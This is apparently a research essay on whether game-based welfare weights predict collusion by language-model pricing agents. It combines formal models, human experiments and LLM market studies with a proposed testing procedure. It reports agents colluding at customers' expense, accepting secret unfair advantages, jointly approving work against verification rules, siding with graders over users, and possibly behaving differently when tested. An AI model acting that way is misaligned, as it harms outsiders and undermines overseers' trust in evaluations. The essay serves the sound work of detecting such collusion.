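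Correlations between games cannot show whether the same process produces the choices in each. Researchers can test this by altering the process in one game and observing play in the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). They compared the model's internal activity in a dictator game under a generous persona, which gave away 49 percent on average, and a selfish one, which gave away 22 percent. They used the difference to construct a direction in that activity that they could strengthen or reverse without mentioning a persona.

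The direction came only from the dictator game, but adjusting it also changed the model's choices in ultimatum, public-good and trust games. In the trust game, strengthening the direction raised the share of its money the model invested from 16.4 percent to 43.2 percent, and reversing it lowered the share to 2.8 percent. Answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the intervention did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

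This is causal evidence that some of the same internal processing affects choices in several games. Cook and colleagues found something similar for two descriptions of the dictator game, and Zhang and colleagues extend the result to games with different rules. But the new evidence comes from one small, older model, and even if games share a process, a weight fitted in one may still predict the wrong amount in another. Without any intervention, the model gave away 46 percent as a dictator but invested only 16 percent in the trust game.

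Part of that difference is compatible with inequality aversion. If the money an investor sends triples and the other player starts with nothing, sending a quarter of the endowment leaves both with the same amount, so an investor who wants equality and expects nothing back should send exactly that much.

Results from the ultimatum game also suggest that the direction represents fairness more than concern for the other player. Strengthening it raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer the model would accept. An agent that simply cared more about the other player's payoff would have become less willing to reject a low offer, since rejection leaves the other player with nothing.

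## What a welfare weight implies about collusion against outsiders

Most of the games discussed so far affect only the payoffs of the people or models playing them. Collusion also harms an outsider who has no move in the game, so forecasting it requires both the weight a player puts on its partner's payoff, w_p, and the weight it puts on the outsider's, w_o.

### A one-off deal

Suppose a deal gains each of two partners g and costs outsiders L in total, and that neither partner can back out once both have accepted. The agent counts its own gain in full, its partner's gain at w_p and the outsiders' loss at w_o, so it accepts if

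g + w_p · g − w_o · L > 0

Let g be 3 and L be 10. A selfish agent gains 3 and accepts. An agent with the same weight w on everyone else accepts if 3 + 3w − 10w is positive, so w must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. By refusing, the agent gives up 3 and leaves the others 7 better off in total. The threshold for repaying cooperation in the Royal Holloway prisoner's dilemma is also 3/7, because the agent there gives up 3 for every 7 the other player gains.

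An agent with a w_p of 0.4 and a w_o of 0 values the deal at 4.2, compared with 3 for the selfish agent, so kindness to partners makes collusion more likely. In general, the agent refuses only if w_o is above 0.3 · (1 + w_p). This threshold is 0.3 for an agent that doesn't care about its partner, 0.42 for one with a w_p of 0.4, and 0.6 for one that values its partner's money as much as its own.

A two-player game can measure at most w_p, the agent's weight on its partner. If a tester finds a weight of 0.4 in a dictator game, the agent's weight on the outsider, w_o, is still unknown. The agent would gain 4.2 from the deal if w_o is 0 and lose 0.8 if w_o is 0.5.

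### Repeated dealings

Real cartels can rarely enforce their agreements in court, so each seller can undercut the other. Collusion therefore depends on how the sellers respond to undercutting. In the simplest arrangement, both collude until one deviates, then compete forever.

Let u_C, u_D and u_N be the agent's utility in a round in which both collude, it alone deviates, or both compete. Patience, δ, is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now, including the chance that there is no next round. Colluding forever is worth u_C/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth u_D now and u_N in every later round, or u_D + δ · u_N/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

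δ ≥ (u_D − u_C) / (u_D − u_N)

Consider the following payoffs per round:

| The agent's choice | Own profit | Partner's profit | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviate while the partner colludes | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Collude | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Compete | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A selfish agent needs a δ of at least 4/7, or 0.57. With a w_p of 0.4, the three utilities become 9, 7 and 2.8, and the threshold falls to 0.32. If w_o is also 0.4, the utilities become 6.6, 3 and 2.8, and the threshold rises to 0.95. The table shows a few more combinations.

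| w_p | w_o | Gain from colluding instead of competing | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | never enough |

The third column shows the value to the agent of colluding once instead of competing, when each partner gains 3 and outsiders lose 10. If this value is negative, the agent prefers competition and won't collude, however patient it is. An agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 needs almost exactly as much patience to collude as a selfish one, so moderate concern for everyone involved can leave the risk of collusion almost unchanged.

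Selfish agents can also collude if they expect to keep dealing with each other, so a low weight on everyone does not protect against collusion. Recent language models seem capable of the necessary reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six models consistently defected in social dilemmas played once. They cooperated far more when they could play repeatedly or sign contracts with side payments, and mostly justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. Repetition produced much less cooperation when partners kept changing. Cooperation in these games did not harm outsiders, but the same reasoning would support a cartel.

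The figure of 0.32 for the kind agent holds only if its partner believes it will retaliate. If the partner deviates and the agent responds by competing, the agent gains 2 and the partner loses 7. An agent that puts a weight above 2/7 (0.29) on a partner who is ahead, and none on outsiders, would rather be exploited than retaliate. A partner who knows this may cheat, so the agent's kindness may cause the cartel to collapse. This is probably rare among people, since even the strong altruists in Zurich put a weight of only 0.19 on a partner who was ahead.

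### Measuring the outsider weight

To estimate w_o, a tester needs choices in which the outsider's payoff varies independently of the partner's. If the outsider always loses exactly what the partner gains, a selfish agent and an agent with a weight of 0.6 on both parties will make identical choices, because the partner's gain and the outsider's loss cancel out for the second agent. Yet the selfish agent would accept the one-off deal above, while the second agent would refuse it because it values the deal at −1.2.

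Three kinds of choice are enough for a basic test. Each row shows changes from a starting point at which the agent can stay.

| Own payoff | Partner | Outsider | The agent accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +10 | 0 | w_p is above 0.3 |
| +3 | 0 | −10 | w_o is below 0.3 |
| +3 | +3 | −10 | w_o is below 0.3 · (1 + w_p) |

The tester can vary the amounts to find where the agent switches, and so estimate w_p from choices like the first and w_o from choices like the second. The third choice is the collusive deal itself, which the tester can leave out of the estimation to check whether the two weights together predict it. If the choices are noisy, the tester can fit a logit model to the changes in all three payoffs. The coefficients are λ, λ · w_p and λ · w_o, and dividing the last two by the first gives the weights.

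The same idea works in strategic games. Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman used one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which the players' payoffs stayed the same but the third party's interests varied. The third party was indifferent to the result in some games, preferred defection in others, and preferred cooperation in the rest. A selfish player with fixed expectations about her partner should treat all the games alike. But a player may also cooperate less because she thinks her partner cares about the outsider. Asking what she expects her partner to do helps separate this from her own concern for the outsider, and so does letting her decide after her partner has already agreed to collude.

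The tester should vary the outsider's starting payoff as well, because an inequality-averse agent's w_o changes sign when the outsider is the richer one.

Among the language-model studies, the experiment by Abels and colleagues comes closest to this design because it varies an environmental outcome separately. But a model might value the environment and customers' money very differently, so the environmental weight is an imperfect substitute for w_o.

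### Do people protect outsiders from a one-off deal?

In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (Haucap, Heldman and Rau, 2022), two players each chose a high or a low price. Each earned €14 if both chose high and €10 if both chose low. If only one chose low, that player got €16 and the other got €8. A passive third person had €6. When a pair of high prices cost this person €3, 38 percent of players chose the high price, compared with 52 percent when it cost the person nothing. Most people who would have cooperated with a partner apparently still did so at an outsider's expense, but a substantial minority did not.

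The experiment also suggests that a game without a victim can miss the relevant trait. Players prone to guilt and shame were less likely to choose the high price when it could hurt the third person, but guilt and shame were unrelated to their choices when it could not. The pattern came from the women. Among those who scored above the median for guilt and shame, 22 percent chose the harmful price, compared with 52 percent of the other women. Only 79 women made these decisions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

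Haucap and colleagues also measured generosity in two-person allocation tasks, but they analysed it as part of a score that combined selfishness with patience. When collusion harmed an outsider, people with high scores colluded more. This fits poorly with the idea that people put the same weight on partners and outsiders. Matching a partner's high price cost a player €2, gave the partner €6 and took €3 from the outsider, so only someone with a common weight above two thirds should have done it. Selfish people would collude more only if generous people gave outsiders much more weight than partners, or followed a rule against harming bystanders. Because the score also includes patience, the result cannot show whether selfish people did collude more.

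#### Small and large harms

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, likewise found that harm to outsiders significantly reduced cooperation among insiders. They varied the size of the harm in a further experiment, reported in a chapter they wrote together for Zhurakhovska's (2014) thesis, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*. Two players earned €5 each if both cooperated and €2.45 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €10 and the other player got nothing. In one version the outsider lost money if either player cooperated, and in the other only if both did.

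| Outsider's loss | Cooperation if either player's cooperation causes harm | Cooperation if only joint cooperation causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| €0.30 | 35% | 21% |
| €2.10 | 20% | 23% |
| €4.80 | 13% | 4% |

Concern for the total payoff cannot explain the decline, because even with a loss of €4.80, the three people had a total of €5.20 if both players cooperated and €4.90 if both defected. Lower expectations of the partner explain only part of the decline. After adjusting for what players expected, Zhurakhovska still found drops of 21 and 32 percentage points for the two larger losses in the first version.

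A constant w_o does not fit these numbers well either. When only joint cooperation caused harm, a loss of 30 cents cut cooperation by 29 points, and a loss seven times as large had about the same effect. Someone who valued the outsider's money as much as her own would give up at most 30 cents to prevent the smaller loss. So unless many players were almost indifferent to begin with, they seem to have objected to causing any harm. The players had already faced the other version, which may have affected their choices. Still, a tester who estimates w_o from small losses could greatly overestimate how much an agent would give up to prevent large ones.

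#### Weaker effects in other games

Some experiments find much less concern for outsiders. In van der Iest and colleagues' dilemmas, the outsider's payoffs did not affect cooperation in aggregate. Zhurakhovska also describes an ultimatum game by Güth and van Damme (1998), in which the proposer divided money among herself, a responder and a passive third person, who got very little. Proposers kept almost everything when the responder could see only the third person's share, so much of their generosity to the responder came from the threat of rejection. An outsider to a cartel usually cannot make such a threat.

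Engel and Rockenbach (2009), in *We Are Not Alone*, had groups of four contribute repeatedly to a public good that helped or harmed three bystanders. They report that both the help and the harm reduced contributions when contributors risked falling behind the bystanders. The reluctance to help bystanders who might get ahead fits a dislike of being behind. According to another version of the paper, however, the effects on bystanders made almost no difference unless the group had formed an explicit norm about contributing.

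Bland and Nikiforakis (2015), in *Coordination with third-party externalities*, studied games in which players had to choose the same option to earn anything. In the basic game from the earlier version of their study, if two players both chose one option, they got 7 each and a third person got an amount that varied. If they both chose the other, they got 5 each and the third person got 4. Players were more willing to give up money to prevent a large loss to the third person than a small one. But many ignored the third person when their own interests conflicted with that person's. The earlier version, *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (2013), reports that a large majority would harm the third person to earn slightly more.

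Such behaviour is consistent with a w_o above zero. Moving from 5 each to 7 each gives g = 2. If the third person lost all 4, a player with a w_p of 0.4 would accept the deal at any w_o below 0.7. A player who expected her partner to choose the harmful option also could not protect the third person by choosing differently, because a mismatch left all three with nothing.

Games between groups help to distinguish indifference from hostility. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) let members of two groups keep their money, pay into a pool that helped their own group, or pay into a second pool that helped their own group equally but also took money from the other group. Contributors mostly chose the harmless pool, so few seem to have had a negative w_o. But because sparing the other group cost them nothing, even a tiny positive w_o would have led to the same choice, and a weight that small would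 not stop a profitable cartel.

### Repeated collusion and markets

In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) tested whether repeated collusion is harder when it hurts an outsider. In their experiment, 120 Norwegian students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75 percent chance after each round of playing another with the same partner. If both players colluded, each earned 40 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. In one treatment, each defection also sent 25 points to a student organisation, so colluding deprived it of money.

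A selfish player needs a δ of only 0.4 to collude here, well below the 0.75 that the continuation rule provides. A player who doesn't care about her partner should not collude if her w_o is above 0.2. In the opening round the students behaved as this condition suggests, with 35 percent colluding at the organisation's expense, compared with 55 percent when there was no outsider. The difference reversed with experience, and over all rounds the rates were 48 percent with the outsider and 37 percent without.

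Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the reversal with a theory by Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in which people put more weight on someone who treats them better than they expected. Students expected less collusion when it hurt the organisation, so a partner who colluded anyway seemed especially kind. By the condition above, if w_p rises from 0 to 0.2, the w_o needed to prevent collusion rises from 0.20 to 0.28. If this explanation is right, w_p grows during the relationship, and a tester who measures it before the relationship begins will underestimate the risk.

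The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks from the number of decisions. Each treatment had only three sessions of 20 students, who kept meeting one another, so a few early experiences could have affected a whole session. The statistical tests accounted for repeated decisions by the same student but not for students influencing one another. Cotten, Li and Santore (2020), in *Social Preferences and Collusion*, found the opposite in a repeated market with two sellers, who restricted output less often when the consumer was a person than when it was a robot. Successful collusion left the human consumer with nothing, which may have been harder to ignore than a slightly smaller budget for a student organisation.

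The most useful human evidence on carry-over comes from Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*. They first measured, outside any market, how much participants cared about a loss to a third party. Participants then became consumers or sellers, and sellers could offer either a "fair" product or an "unfair" one that harmed the third party if traded. Sellers who had shown more concern offered the fair product more often, and consumers who had shown more concern were more likely to buy the fair product or nothing.

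In some markets the sellers could also agree on which products to offer, though they still competed on price. Only pairs with little concern for the third party used this opportunity to offer different products, which raised prices and led to more trade in fair goods. Across all pairs, the opportunity had no significant effect on prices or on trade in fair goods. Sellers' measured concern for the third party thus helped predict how they would use a chance to coordinate, but the experiment did not test whether it predicts price-fixing.

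The level of concern may carry over less well than the ranking. Gomez Martinez and colleagues based their markets on experiments that Bartling, Weber and Yao ran in Switzerland and China. The Tinbergen Institute's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), which announces a talk by Weber, summarises the results. Consumers showed less concern for third parties in markets than people did in comparable individual choices, and the difference was much smaller in Switzerland than in China. Outside markets, Swiss and Chinese participants were equally concerned, yet cheap production that harmed others was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. A tester who measured w_o only outside the market would have predicted equal harm in both countries.

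## Whether game measurements predict collusion by deployed agents

Gomez Martinez and colleagues measured people's concern for a third party before letting them trade, to check whether that concern predicted their behavior as sellers. To run the same test on language models, researchers would estimate w_o in a set of games, put the agents in a market, and check whether those with a low w_o colluded more. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have studied the collusion itself, mostly in simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) explains that firms began using language models to set prices too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

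### Simulated markets

Much of the pricing research builds on an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024). They had two GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, set prices in a simulated market for 300 periods. The agents saw recent prices and could leave themselves short notes but could not communicate with each other. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the agents soon charged more than competing firms would, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more.

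Lee extended the design to four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning off or set to its minimum. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table covers the markets where all four sellers used the same model. The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column gives Affonso's cooperation rates for the two models in both studies.

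| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled | Cooperation in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 | 39–40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 | – |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 | 1.5% |

The model that cooperated more in games also colluded more, but with only two models, this would happen half the time by chance. The comparison does show that relying on cooperation rates is risky. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in games and earned less than the competitive profit here, yet its customers paid the highest prices of all, far above the level that would have been best for the sellers. A tester who took its low cooperation rate as a sign of safety would have been right about collusion but would have missed the harm to customers.

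Some of the high prices seem to have little to do with caring about anyone's payoff. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Four of the 20 Gemini markets then stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. It is also unclear whether fear of retaliation kept prices high, since after the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their price only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them.

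Even a market that settles at a sensible price says little about the sellers' weights. If a seller treats each period as a separate game and counts customers' losses at w_o, its best price in Lee's market, when all four sellers charge the same, satisfies

price − cost = 0.25 · (1 − w_o) / (1 − q − 3 · w_p · q)

where q is the share of customers who buy from each seller. This is one equation with two unknown weights. The average Claude price of 1.91 fits a seller with a w_p of 0.80 and no concern for customers, but it fits a w_p of 0.89 and a w_o of 0.2 equally well. A selfish seller that expects its rivals to keep their prices high only as long as it does the same might also charge 1.91.

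Prompts also affect prices, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that encouraging a small DeepSeek model to collude increased its gain from collusion by 38 percent. Telling it to avoid collusion reduced profits but raised prices considerably, so customers were worse off. The same kind of instruction worked better on GPT-5.4. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over different horizons. It finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the horizons differ, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting.

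In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which buyers and sellers both post prices. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Collusion also varied with the model, oversight, and urgent messages from authority figures. None of these market studies appears to have measured the models' cooperativeness beforehand.

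### Preferences trained in one game and tested in a market

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, came closest to testing whether preferences in games carry over to market behaviour, though they instilled the preferences instead of measuring them. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned from solutions that maximised its own payoff, while the other's solutions also included a Kantian concern like the one van Leeuwen and Alger studied in people. Both versions then set prices in a market with two sellers.

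| Agent | Prompt that hints at collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | close to the monopoly price | slightly above the competitive price |
| Trained to be selfish | moderately above the competitive price | at the competitive price |
| Trained to be Kantian | above the competitive price, but lowest of the three | well below the competitive price |

Training on games without customers clearly changed how the agents treated customers, but the utility function probably isn't what carried over. A Kantian seller who considers only the two sellers looks at how much it would earn if its rival charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price. Such a seller should therefore charge more than a selfish one, but the trained agent charged less. Perhaps the training also made the agent consider customers, or taught it some broader idea of acting morally.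 A tester who had measured the Kantian weight in games and put it into a formula for sellers' profits would have wrongly predicted higher prices.

### Instructed weights and enacted weights

In other experiments, the agents' instructions specify whose interests they should serve, and the question is whether their actions follow. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, had teams of agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or run hospital departments. Everyone is supposed to maximise the team's total reward, but two or more agents may form a coalition. An agent's objective is

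(1 − λ) · team's total + λ · coalition's total

The team's total includes the coalition's, so this equals the coalition's reward plus (1 − λ) times everyone else's. The welfare weights are then w_p = 1 and w_o = 1 − λ. An agent with these weights would accept the one-off deal from the previous section if λ is above 0.4.

Nakamura and colleagues distinguish the λ implied by the prompt from the λ implied by the agents' behaviour. They look for signs of the second in two measures rather than estimating it as a number. One is a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how collusive the messages are. The other is the coalition advantage, which measures how much closer coalition members come to their best available reward than the other agents do.

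In a test for unprompted collusion, two agents received a private channel while their instructions stayed unchanged (λ = 0). Across 19 models, the agents' messages became more collusive, with the average rating rising by 0.51 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). There is no clear evidence that their actions became more collusive, since the coalition advantage rose by 0.31 with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

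*COLOSSEUM* reports in its abstract that most models show a propensity to collude. This claim rests partly on the finding that coalition advantage rose by any amount in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance. GPT-4.1 Mini showed a significant increase when the researchers ran it on 50 sets of tasks, but they had chosen it because its first result was high. Even a real advantage could arise because two agents who can exchange more messages coordinate better, without caring any less about the others.

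When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. In a test with Kimi K2, a plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward gave the coalition a larger advantage than stronger prompts that called for deception and manipulation. In the hospital simulation, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. A welfare weight does not measure an agent's skill or means, and an agent with a low w_o may do little harm if it lacks either.

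### How instability enters a forecast

Suppose an agent puts the same weight w on everyone, so that it accepts the one-off deal if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. A tester estimates w at 0.40 from one game with one persona. In this invented example, the sampling error is 0.03, the weight in a new game typically differs from the weight in the tested game by 0.15, and a new persona typically changes it by another 0.20. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the total spread is

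√(0.03² + 0.15² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.25

There is about a 55 percent chance that the deployed agent's weight is below the threshold, in which case it colludes. A tester who accounted only for sampling error would have put that chance above 80 percent.

The next table compares ways of spending a larger testing budget, and adds an agent with an estimated weight of 0.65.

| Tests | Spread | Chance of collusion, estimate 0.40 | Chance of collusion, estimate 0.65 |
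|---|---|---|---|
| One game, one persona | 0.25 | 55% | 19% |
| The same with 100 times as many queries | 0.25 | 55% | 19% |
| Eight games and eight personas, averaged | 0.19 | 56% | 12% |
| Eight games with the persona used in deployment | 0.11 | 60% | 2.5% |

Running more queries barely reduces the spread. Adding games and personas reduces it, but only to about 0.18 however many the tester adds, because half of the variance comes from the peculiarities of the deployment itself. Testing with the deployed persona removes that source of variance. For the agent at 0.40, the forecast stays close to even with a smaller spread because the estimate is so near the threshold. Extra tests may still help in that case by moving the estimate away from 0.40.

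The threshold is uncertain too. If outsiders lose 8 from the deal instead of 10, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the first forecast rises from 55 to 79 percent. Collusion also takes at least two agents. If two sellers each have a 55 percent chance of being willing and their weights are independent, the chance that both are willing is 30 percent. If they are copies of one model with the same persona, their weights are the same and that chance is 55 percent.

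All of this assumes that the deployment is drawn from the same population of games as the tests. Abels and colleagues found that models without a persona had weights near 1 in elicitation tasks and near 0 in games. A tester who used only elicitation tasks would have made the same large error in each one, and averaging would not have reduced it.

### What a test can miss

A model that recognises it is being tested can bias the results of every game in the same direction. Nakamura and colleagues made their simulations interactive and realistic to reduce this risk, but did not measure whether the models knew they were being tested. Models may also choose whatever they think will score well. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions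 sided more with the grader. If such a model believes that a grader rewards fairness, its measured w_o could be high in every test and low in a market that rewards profit.

A test can also make a model look safer than it is by openly describing an opportunity as unfair. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that ten of twelve models accepted secret advantages at least 98 percent of the time even when the offer said they were unfair. The other two always refused these offers, but accepted between 49 and 100 percent of the time when the offer did not mention unfairness.

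Short tests with fresh agents miss habits that form over time. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code. The rules let agents approve work only after seeing a complete log, but the log was too long to send, and a reward for correct verdicts encouraged them to approve anyway. Once a pair had twice approved each other's work against the rules, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under new conditions. Pairs of the three models still broke the rule together in 56, 97 and 100 percent of episodes when told that the rewards had stopped, but never did when their memories were wiped.

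The harm to outsiders in this experiment is less clear than in a cartel. When complete logs could be sent, the same agents rejected all but 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work, so they had not agreed to let bad code through. The result shows how long a shared habit can last, but it is little evidence about w_o. It does mean that an agent tested with an empty memory at the start of every game may behave differently from one that has worked with the same partner for months.

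Retraining can also make a measurement obsolete. Lee calls the propensity to collude a fixed characteristic of the model. *PROVE* (2026) states that it is not fixed, and reports that fewer than 200 training interactions reduced collusion from 65 to 1 percent between agents that check each other's work, with no detectable loss in task success. The two findings are compatible, since models can differ under the same prompt and still change quickly with training.

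The role an agent is given also matters. In a simulated software workplace, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that describing Claude as a steward responsible for every agent's results raised its giving to other agents to the maximum the measure allowed. Leaving the length of the game out of the prompt can matter too. When Yao and colleagues did not say how many rounds there would be, their agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

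### A defensible procedure

A hotel company that wants to know whether its pricing agent will collude with rival hotels' agents should build several games that resemble the job, perhaps eight, with different numbers of rivals, profit margins and ways of harming guests. In each game, guests' losses should vary independently of rivals' profits. Human laboratory games predicted everyday behaviour better when they closely resembled it, which is a reason to use hotel prices and guests instead of tokens.

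The tester should use the deployed scaffolding with several rewordings of the prompt, and start some runs from long histories with a partner. Cahyono's method of saving a history and resuming it under changed conditions would work well for those runs, because any differences between them must come from the change or from chance.

The tester should then cross-validate by whole games, leaving out each game in turn, fitting the weights on the other seven and forecasting collusion in the one left out. The errors on the omitted games give an estimate of the spread between games, which replaces the invented 0.15. If the forecasts do no better than the average collusion rate in the other seven games, the tester should drop the weights.

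The company should report the result as a range, such as 10 to 40 percent depending on the wording and the rivals, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its prompt changes. Once the agent is in use, the company should track prices as well as profits, because GPT-5 Nano's profits alone would have looked like fierce competition. It should also check both messages and actions, since Nakamura and colleagues found that one can look collusive without the other. A rule in the prompt is not enough, because in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that Lee describes, telling agents not to collude failed to reduce collusion, while external enforcement did.

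### Measuring collusion directly

A company that can simulate its market this well could count how often the agents collude in the simulation instead of estimating their welfare weights. This test needs no utility function or assumed threshold. It also captures collusion from causes that a welfare weight leaves out, such as Gemini's tendency to open at 3.00. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that agents should need certification before they make market decisions.

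Direct measurements of collusion also have to carry over to new conditions, and Lee's data allow a rough check. Lee ran four markets with a single model each and seven with mixtures of models. If each mixture's collusion index is forecast by averaging its models' single-model indices, the forecasts correlate with the results at about 0.8, though the mixtures share models and there are only seven of them. The average error is 0.22. For the market with all four models, the forecast is 0.40 and the result is 0.02. Changing the rivals can therefore reduce substantial collusion to almost none, even when the market and prompts stay the same.

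Direct tests are weakest for rare events. If an agent never colludes in 300 independent runs, its collusion rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 pricing decisions a month would collude about 100 times a month. Direct tests also cannot cover situations that nobody has thought to simulate, such as a new kind of contract between sellers. For these, a tester needs some model of what the agent values. With w_p and w_o, the tester can at least make a definite prediction about what the agent will do if the gain doubles or the harm halves.

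That argument is a reason to have a model, but it doesn't show that this model is accurate. Where a realistic simulation is possible, the direct count deserves more trust until someone shows that an outsider weight predicts collusion in games that weren't used to estimate it. The weights can still help testers decide what to simulate. If an agent's estimated weights suggest it would find a certain kind of deal attractive, testers can simulate that deal and see whether the agent accepts.
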